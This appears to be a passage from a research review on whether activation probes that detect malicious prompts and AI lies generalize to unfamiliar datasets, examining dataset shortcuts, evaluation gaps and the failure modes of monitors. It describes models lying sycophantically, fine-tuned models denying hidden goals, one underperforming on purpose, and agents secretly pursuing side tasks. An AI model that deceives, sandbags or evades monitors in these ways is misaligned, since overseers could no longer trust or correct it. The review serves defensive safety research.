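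| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation gives the models nearly the same scores, and it ranks both Qwen probes above the Llama probe even though the Llama probe beats them by at least 6.7 points on unfamiliar datasets. The true gaps may be slightly larger for the last three models, because Fomin chose which layer to use by its LODO accuracy. Model size alone doesn't seem to help much. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B had a LODO AUC of 0.910, although Fomin did not run the matching cross-validation at that scale.

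### When the dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so in these eleven a prompt's source determines its label. All 10,114 prompts in Mosscap, the merged password-extraction set, are malicious and come with the same system prompt about a secret password. A probe that detects this system prompt can label them all correctly without representing anything about the attack.

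Fomin's counts allow a rough estimate of how well a classifier could do by recognizing datasets alone. A rule that gave every prompt the majority label of its dataset would be right on all 64,042 prompts in the single-class datasets and on about 30,400 of the 40,992 others, for an accuracy of about 90%. A rule that scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97, which is higher than the probe's LODO result and not far below its cross-validation result. Neither rule would be of any use on prompts from other datasets.

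Single-class datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because gaps also appear in datasets that mix the two classes. Six datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with accuracy when the whole source was missing from training:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Familiar source | Source held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
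| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

(The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps mean little.)

Knowing that a prompt comes from Jayavibhav, a collection of prompt injections and harmless prompts, predicts its label no better than chance. The probe's 94.5% accuracy must therefore come from differences between the malicious and benign prompts within that dataset. If the attacks were written from a few templates and the harmless prompts came from elsewhere, the templates would predict the label in Jayavibhav but not in other datasets. Separately, Fomin compared accuracy under cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, and found an average gap of 12.5 points across five mixed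 datasets. Including the sixth dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, would have raised the average to 41.1 points.

Part of these gaps may come from differing definitions of "malicious" rather than from leakage. The 18 datasets range from password extraction to political bias, and their makers probably didn't agree on what counts as malicious. A probe that had learned one reasonable definition would lose accuracy on a dataset that used another, even if it relied on no shortcut. LODO measures the total loss without separating these causes.

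### What an average over datasets hides

With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent when that dataset was absent from training. These attacks are instructions planted in the output of an AI agent's tools. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. On benign data, it correctly classified 99.6% of the Dolly instructions as benign, but only 82.6% of the Enron emails. These strengths do not carry over between language models, as a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

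Some of the low figures come from the choice of threshold. If every harmful prompt in a new dataset scores 0.3 and every benign prompt scores 0.1, the probe ranks them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the harmful prompts. Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 for Deepset and BIPIA to 0.73 for Jayavibhav, and developers can't tune the threshold on a dataset they don't have yet.

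David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided relying on a threshold by measuring how well a probe ranked each held-out dataset's malicious prompts above one shared pool of benign prompts. Their Llama probe had an AUC of 0.809 on HarmBench and 0.983 on AdvBench. It still missed many malicious prompts when they set a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, catching 24.2% of HarmBench and 77.7% of AdvBench.

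LODO can also be too easy a test, because the training data may include datasets similar to the held-out one. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, so leaving out only one keeps similar prompts in training. When Fomin left out both, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Losing any style the two datasets share may explain part of this drop, but removing both also removes most of the plain harmful requests, and a probe may need some of those to learn the intended concept. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

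### The retention score

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin trained a second kind on SAE features instead of raw activations, since a person can look up what each feature responds to. The *retention score* then measures how much a feature's weight depends on any single dataset. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on everything, and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> is its weight in a probe trained without dataset *i*, the score is

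*r<sub>j</sub>* = min<sub>*i*</sub> ( *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w<sub>j</sub>* )

A score near 1 means the weight hardly changes, whichever dataset is held out. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its score is below 0.5.

For example, a hypothetical feature might respond to an email's subject line and have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight is 1.9 without Dolly and 2.1 without HarmBench, which gives ratios of 0.95 and 1.05. Without LLMail, a dataset of malicious emails, most of the remaining emails with subject lines are benign ones from Enron, so the weight falls to −0.4 and the ratio to −0.2. The score is the lowest ratio, so *r* = −0.2 and the feature counts as a shortcut. The full probe treated it as a sign of malicious email only because LLMail consists of malicious emails.

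The score can also flag a feature that represents the right concept. Suppose another feature responds to attempts to extract a password, which the detector should catch, and nearly all such attempts in the training data come from Mosscap. Without Mosscap, the feature would be of little use to the probe in training, and its weight might fall from 2.0 to 0.3, for a score of 0.15. A low score therefore shows that a feature depends on one dataset. This could be because the feature is a shortcut or because it responds to a rare type of attack.

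Among the 50 features with the largest weights, Fomin counted 14 shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). Mosscap accounted for six of the 14 and LLMail for three, so the worry about rare attacks is a practical one. The share on Llama also depends heavily on the threshold, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7. At 0.5, it rises to 43% if the top 200 features are counted instead of the top 50. It is perhaps safest to conclude that dependence on single datasets is common, without relying much on any one percentage.

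Fomin compared the flagged features with the others on four further measures. The flagged features carried less information about the label and responded to malicious prompts much less evenly across datasets. These results support the score as a measure of dependence on particular datasets, but a feature that responds to a rare attack would show the same two patterns.

Six of the 14 flagged features responded at least 1.5 times as often to malicious prompts as to benign ones, so a developer who checked only those response rates would have thought them sound. One of the six kept 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

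### Directions that identify a dataset

A probe can use a prompt's source only if the activations reveal it, so Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with SAE features and 89.1% with the raw activations of the last layer, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The activations clearly contain information about the source, but this doesn't show that a detector of malicious prompts uses it.

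To test whether the probe used information about which dataset a prompt came from, Fomin removed each prompt's component along the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguished the datasets, then reran LODO. The probe's accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas it should have risen if those directions carried only shortcuts. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by an average of only 0.02 points. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

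The original probe also relied on these directions more than chance would predict. By Fomin's measure, about 9.2% of its weight vector lay in the 16-dimensional space they span, compared with an expected 0.4% (16 out of 4,096). Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset identity and safety partly overlap, but does not claim this proves that one causes the other.

A simpler reason to expect some overlap between dataset identity and malice is that most of the datasets contain only one class, so telling them apart includes telling malicious collections from benign ones. Even if a language model represented malice along a single direction, a classifier trained to name the datasets would use that direction, and the projection would delete part of it. The test shows that one cannot safely remove dataset identity as measured on these datasets, but it doesn't show whether the two signals would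 still overlap if every source contained both classes.

Other standard remedies did little better. Fomin tried training a representation from which a second network could not identify the dataset, and weighting datasets, attack categories or classes differently. The largest gain from any of the seven interventions was 0.7 points, from deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma.

### What removing fourteen features can show

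Deleting the 14 flagged features on Llama lowered the SAE probe's AUC by 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. On individual datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 2.8 points on Deepset to a loss of 2.4 on Jayavibhav. If shortcuts cause the gap, removing them should have helped more.

Fomin attributes this to redundancy, since many SAE features respond to similar things. If five features respond to the layout of an email and a developer removes one, the probe can still detect the layout from the other four. The 14 features came from only the 50 with the largest weights, and the count for the top 200 suggests that the probe had dozens of others with low retention scores.

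The choice of measure may also have hidden an effect. The 0.1-point change is in the average AUC over the mixed datasets (called pooled AUC in the main text, but defined this way in the appendix). AUC needs both classes, so the average excludes the 11 single-class datasets, where source predicts the label best. The experiment also used the SAE probe, while the headline gap of 8.4 points was measured with the probe on raw activations.

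Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. *Prompted to Discriminate* goes further, describing the earlier study as finding that dataset shortcuts in SAE features do not causally account for the gap. The ablation doesn't support a conclusion that broad. It shows that these 14 features are not necessary for the probe's performance on mixed datasets, but it provides little evidence about the combined effect of all dataset-dependent features. A more direct test would be to put an attack into the layout of an Enron email and check whether its score falls.

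### Why *False Sense of Security* found a larger collapse

A drop from 0.996 to 0.912 looks mild beside the collapse that Wang and colleagues found on AdvBench and HarmBench. (The team withdrew a version of the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure and posted a corrected one in December. Wang and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of ACL in July 2026.)

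Wang and colleagues report accuracy on collections of only harmful prompts, with the probe's threshold fixed in advance, so a general drop in scores can reduce accuracy to zero. Fomin's 0.912 is an AUC, which depends only on how the prompts rank against each other. The fair comparison is with Fomin's accuracy at a fixed threshold, which was 42.8% on HarmBench and 90.8% on AdvBench. When Fomin held out both collections, as Wang and colleagues did, the probe still detected 44.6% of the prompts in them. In the runs with ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca, none of the Wang team's probes exceeded 15.2% on either collection.

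Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, so the probe could use any difference between the two to tell them apart. With 16 datasets in training, a rule such as "questions are harmful" would fail on some of them, and the probe would have to learn a more general rule.

The small number of prompts made this worse. The team used at most 500 from each dataset, which left about 800 for training after setting aside a fifth. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 800 points, so the training data could do little to make the classifier rely on harm rather than grammar or topic.

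Taking the harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval instead of ForbiddenQuestions made a large difference. Probes on the last layer of three models then caught between 34.2% and 43.4% of AdvBench, though they still scored at least 99.5% on familiar sources. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on AdvBench also depended on the layer. It was 23.3% in the first layer and 41.7% in the last, while accuracy on the familiar sources changed by less than two points.

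### Word counts as a baseline

Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on *n-grams*, short runs of consecutive words, and these did about as well as the probes on familiar sources. A near-perfect score on familiar sources is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a concept of harm, because a method with no access to a language model's activations can do about as well. Still, similar scores do not show that the two methods use the same information. Testing both on an unfamiliar source could reveal a difference, but the team ran the n-gram classifiers only on familiar ones.

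In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize harmful requests and then applied them unchanged to prompts from an external source. The probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.607. If the probes had relied only on word frequencies, their AUCs should have fallen with the classifier's.

The result is somewhat more credible because the team had already found leakage in its own earlier experiments, where the numbering of test items correlated with their labels and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. Before running the new study, the team fixed the numbering and kept repeated requests in the same split. It acknowledges that near-duplicates and cues to a prompt's source could still affect the result.

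In contrast, *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that the AUC of its probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the words that best predicted the label were removed. This strongly suggests that the probes depended on vocabulary. An AUC below 0.10 means that they consistently ranked the altered malicious prompts below the benign ones, whereas probes with no usable signal left would score near 0.5. Some of these apparent errors could be correct classifications of the remaining text, because removing words also changes the content. A request for help with a bomb, for example, may no longer be harmful once the word "bomb" is gone.

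### Do the cleaned prompts rule out a concept of harm?

The most persuasive evidence in *False Sense of Security* is the test on cleaned prompts, which are harmful prompts rewritten to be harmless. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B with three types of classifier, including a small neural network. All three were 99.0% accurate on familiar data, but each labelled at least 70% of the cleaned prompts malicious, so the failure was not limited to one type of classifier.

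The cleaned prompts are not perfect controls. The instructions asked for harmless words that resembled the originals in sound or shape, and gave the examples of changing "bomb" to "book" and "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A person might well read the second as a misspelt request about laundering. Other cleaned prompts would be odd and unlike anything in the harmless training data. This oddness could explain some of the false alarms, but probably not most of them, because the probes usually accepted the same content in a different style.

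The team tested harmless prompts in both their original form and a new one, but tested harmful prompts only in their original form. If the probes had flagged harmful prompts in a new form, they would have been responding to harm as well as phrasing. The poor results on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that the probes would have missed many of these prompts, but those datasets also differ in topic and length, so they are only a rough substitute.

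The team also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis, and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions clustered together. Sentence structure can easily account for more variation than harm does, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts reliably but by a small distance would not show up in such a plot.

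The controls don't settle whether the activations contain a usable concept of harm, but another experiment in the same paper suggests that they do. Three language models, when asked whether a prompt was safe, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. Fomin suggests that the reverse can also happen, with a model detecting something malicious that it has trouble articulating. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 7.1% of indirect injections, while the probe on its activations caught 66.7%, with somewhat more false alarms.

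A concept that the model uses when asked for a judgement may be hard to find in its activations otherwise. David and Fomin followed the user's text with a short instruction to classify the message and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on Llama by an average of 3.8 points across nine held-out datasets, and from 0.809 to 0.911 on HarmBench. The gain was almost the same when the instruction offered the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign", so the word "malicious" did not cause it.

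They also looked for a common direction without training a probe. For each source of attacks, they took the difference between the average activations of benign prompts and of malicious prompts from all the other sources, then checked whether this direction separated the held-out attacks from the benign pool. The average AUC was 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen. On Gemma it was 0.74, but adding text after the user's message raised it to about 0.93.

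A direction that transfers this well is hard to explain by features specific to any single dataset. It could still reflect something that attack collections share and ordinary chat lacks, such as an artificial or adversarial style. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harm itself.

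## Honesty tests and the transfer of lie detectors

Lie detectors can rely on shortcuts, just as detectors of harmful prompts do, but the concept they are meant to detect is harder to define. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and with a language model it may also depend on the role the model is playing and what the listener expects to hear. A lie detector can therefore fail a new test because it learned a shortcut, or because the people who made the test meant something else by "lie".

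### Two ways to train a lie detector

In the simplest method, researchers write true and false sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France", into a model's reply, record the activations, and train a probe to separate the true from the false. This truth probe can serve as a lie detector if the model represents its own lies in the same way as the false sentences.

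The other common method uses pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. One system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other asks for a deceptive person. The same sentence about the world follows both prompts as the reply. The probe is trained to tell which prompt came before the reply, using every token of it except the last five. Leaving out those tokens mostly keeps the probe from using whether the sentence is true.

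The instruction is then the only difference between the two classes, and that difference remains when the test uses new facts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC and the facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But the prompts would also matter most if the probes detected the instruction itself. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires lies that nobody asked for, or honest statements that follow a request to lie.

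Testing a lie detector in a new language may not remove the instruction to lie from the prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The prompts that produced the lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. That removes length as a cue, but the prompts still differ in content. If the prompts that produced the lies include a request to lie in every language, the probe could be detecting that request.

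Fine-tuning can leave a similar trace. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. In four of the five models, probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUCs of at least 0.993 on MMLU's exam questions. Switching to MMLU changed the subject matter but not the fine-tuning, and according to the paper, the probes may be responding to marks that fine-tuning left on the activations.

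### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied both the subject and what counts as a lie. They began with five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
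- ethical (judgements of whether an action is wrong)

Each set except the ethical one has about 1,200 statements, half of them true. Some of the false ones add a "not", while others change a number or swap a name, so a probe cannot do well just by detecting negation.

For *sycophantic lying*, the team first asked the model multiple-choice science questions to find out what it believed, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. The model counted as lying if it gave up its own answer for the user's, which Llama 3.3 70B did 8.5% of the time. The team paired each lie with a case in which the same expert preferred the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish the lie.

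Each example in the *expectation-inverted* set starts with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. The user expects falsehoods, so the team labels true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

On Llama 3.3 70B, every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But their AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance, probably because it had partly learned to associate true statements with lying.

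In four of the five truth types, the model's statement follows the same request, "Please tell me a fact." The ethical set has another format, so the request cannot explain all of the transfer. But in all five, the user presumably expects a true answer, so a false statement also breaks an expectation. The expectation-inverted set separates falsehood from broken expectations. On that set, a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank nearly every pair in the wrong order and score close to 0, while one that tracked only broken expectations would score close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probe tracks a mixture of the two, or that the unfamiliar prompt disrupted both signals.

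The labels in the expectation-inverted set are also open to dispute. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, whatever role the model is playing. By that rule, the labels would flip, and a detector that had scored perfectly would score 0. Developers have to choose a definition of lying before they can say whether such a result shows a failure.

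Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe, so a direction that works for all of them exists. But the training data included examples of every kind of lie in the test, so this result does not show that broad training would catch a kind missing from that data. Holding out each domain in turn would test that better. The team warns that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

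### Shared and separate directions

The "spectrum" in the hypothesis runs from directions that mark truth in every domain to directions that mark it in only one. To find the general ones, the team trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test of concealed insider trading.

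After removing the directions that several domains shared, the team trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Accuracy on the training domain therefore cannot show whether a probe uses a shared direction or a domain-specific one.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the directions that linearly predicted truth in one domain, then retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains. Transfer survived between some pairs of domains and failed completely between others, so some directions must be shared by a few domains but not the rest. A lie detector validated on one new topic may therefore fail on the next, because the first topic may share a direction with the training data that the second lacks.

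Adding a direction that detects truth may also do little to make a model's answers more truthful. The team added different directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, multiplying those odds by about 0.93. Both effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions learned from factual statements. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that detecting deception well does not guarantee being able to control it.

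Training a model to be an assistant changes these directions. In the base versions of two Llama models, which lack this training, probes trained on plain statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so its size depends partly on how one fits the probe. Still, developers should probably retest a lie detector whenever they train the model further.

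### Can geometry forecast transfer?

If two probes point in the same direction, each should work on the other's data. The usual measure of this is the cosine similarity of their weights, but across pairs of domains it explained only 56% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56). Ying and colleagues propose the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* instead:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w<sub>A</sub>*, *w<sub>B</sub>*) = *w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>T</sup> Σ *w<sub>B</sub>* / ( √(*w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>T</sup> Σ *w<sub>A</sub>*) × √(*w<sub>B</sub>*<sup>T</sup> Σ *w<sub>B</sub>*) )

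Here *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* are the lists of weights of probes trained on domain A and on the test domain, B. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. The expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test items.

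Suppose activations have only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear nearly opposed. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because their weights differ only on the dimension that hardly varies. The two probes would therefore rank most items alike. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions at each layer, but the team estimates that fewer than 100 matter much for this data, so the ordinary cosine is very noisy.

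The new measure had an R² of 0.98. Computing it requires *w<sub>B</sub>*, a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, so it can't forecast whether a lie detector will work there before those labels exist. A developer who has the labels could run the old probe on the examples and measure its AUC directly.

The close fit is also less surprising than it looks, because a nearly perfect probe on the test domain gives scores that almost reproduce the labels. A correlation with its scores is therefore close to a correlation with the right answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) checked this on other data. The Mahalanobis measure had an R² of 0.82, against 0.19 for the ordinary cosine, but the correlation between a detector's scores and the labels fitted better still, at 0.93. The measure is best regarded as an after-the-fact explanation of transfer, though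 it does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model has separate representations of truth.

### Lies about what a model knows

Several recent studies draw on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The benchmark covers seven situations. Of these, lie detectors do worst when the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows.

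In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried several kinds of probe on four of these datasets. The table compares their ordinary linear probe with probes from three other studies. It gives the AUC on new items from the source the probes were trained on, and on items from other sources.

| Study | Model | Familiar source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | above 0.95 | about 0.55 on the two hard sets |
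| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets | 0.689 on average |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.93 on average | 0.47 on average |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.983 on average | 0.732 on average |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the designs differ. Natarajan's and Moustafa's teams trained separate probes for the two columns, and Moustafa's familiar-source probes used the model's activations after a follow-up question. Even so, drops of 25 points or more are much larger than the 8 to 17 points Fomin found with detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin trained on many datasets at once, while most of these probes were trained on a single source or one pair of instructions.

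On the denials of hazardous knowledge, five of Moustafa and colleagues' probes had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19. They conclude that the model represents these lies in the reverse of the way it represents ordinary fabrications. The wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. In Llama's version of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. By the formula for a yes-or-no cue, a rule that flags every denial has an AUC of (125/139 + 1 − 135/2,000)/2, or 0.916. A rule that treats denials as a sign of honesty would score 0.084. A probe that had learned to associate modest answers with honesty could therefore score as low as these did without any reversed representation of lying. (The counts for Mistral, which Moustafa and colleagues used, are different.)

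The same doubt applies to high scores on this dataset. Probes trained on it scored 0.94 to 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues treat these scores as a ceiling on what the activations reveal, but the wording of denials could account for much of the probes' success.

Al Zami and colleagues removed differences in wording by keeping only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama. They tested directions made by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for each group. Their main direction scored 0.912 on the whole dataset but 0.721 on the identical replies. The lower score is within the range expected by chance, since 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or more. Lies and honest denials answer different questions, and a random direction can pick up some of that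 difference.

They also built a direction from what the model knows by comparing questions it can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. On identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, clearly above the range for random directions. It was only narrowly above that range on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were just 34 lies. The direction could be detecting knowledge or some other difference between the questions.

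As with detectors of malicious prompts, a lie detector could rank replies well and still miss lies at a fixed threshold. An instruction-pair probe had an AUC of 0.936 on Llama's full set of hazardous-knowledge replies, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of responses to ordinary instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should stop looking for a universal detector and match each probe to a type of lie. The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the test results. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching seems to help if a developer already has examples of the lies to be caught.

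### When the prompt gives the answer away

von Klinski and colleagues tested directly whether lie detectors rely on the prompt. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. In the straightforward version of the test, the true answers come from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, so the system prompt alone reveals the label. Most of the existing probes they tried had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

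The team then placed both answers under the character's prompt. An instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and a probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. But a probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset in which the true and false answers follow the same prompt, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. This is expected if probes use the prompt only when it predicted the label in training.

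Another test separated truth from obedience. The model was told to put its answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. Every existing probe except one scored below 0.4, and the exception had its labels more or less reversed on the role-play responses. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032, so it almost always rated correct answers that broke the instruction as more deceptive than wrong answers that followed it. Natarajan and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern, in which a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was instructed to protect the company's reputation and the standard instruction-pair probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive.

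But obedience cannot explain every failure. The DolusChat probe did well under the characters' prompts, where the true answer also goes against the instructions.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts plus questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They labelled the answers by whether they were correct, so obedience no longer went with truth. This probe scored 1.000 on the test with square brackets and on two similar tests, which says little because the training data was designed to remove those shortcuts. Its 0.976 on role-play with shared prompts is better evidence. The characters and most of the topics were new, although the training data did include prompts under which the false answer was the obedient one.

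Other shortcuts may remain after the known ones are removed. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three shortcut tests, but its AUC was 0.171 on role-play with shared prompts.

### A much wider training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that lie detectors can generalize. Its training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including ordinary chats, deception games and false reports about tool use. In nearly all of them, a falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the team could label it without examining the model's beliefs.

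About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the follow-up. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. Neither the earlier answer nor the reply is enough by itself to predict the label, so a probe has to use the relation between them. The team also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and message count.

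The probes did well on tasks that look quite different. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. The best probe detected the secret steps with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. In BashArena, a similar test, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The agent's instructions mention the secret task, but steps taken before the agent starts on it count as harmless, so a probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps.

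Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a transcript cannot reveal. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Whether a model's denial is true depends only on its training. The probes separated true from false denials with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The AUCs were 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. For that model, the AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

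Such tests work only if the model still believes what it denies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that many earlier models of this kind do not meet this requirement, because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it or repeat it automatically. Seven of the eight models here come from that paper, which verified their hidden beliefs.

Differences in wording cannot explain these results, but a trace of the fine-tuning might. The developers trained each model to deny its own goal, so a practised denial could look different in the activations from an unpractised one. One model has a hidden goal only when the system prompt says that the user is a business customer. The AUC for its denials was 0.997 with business customers and 0.75 with free-tier users. The detector could be tracking belief, but it could also be tracking practised denials, since the model practised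 them only for business customers.

The probes may also reveal little more than asking the model directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared them with a simple baseline, the model's relative probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. Across the eight models, this baseline had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the team's most elaborate probe.

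It is unclear which feature of FIBS made the difference. Detection in SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 transcripts. But every smaller set drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment did not test whether more kinds of lie also help. Elaborate probes were not essential, since the four types of probe, one of which was a set of linear probes, scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models.

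In other studies, training on varied lies has not been enough to make lie detectors generalize well. Anthropic fine-tuned models to detect lies, but they barely outperformed prompted models on the harder generalization tests. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026), a summary of that work, the training data came from 12 settings, and the AUC fell from 0.95 on familiar lies to between 0.70 and 0.75 on other categories. Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result, but they used only 1,000 examples. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes ranked lies and honest answers significantly the wrong way round on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

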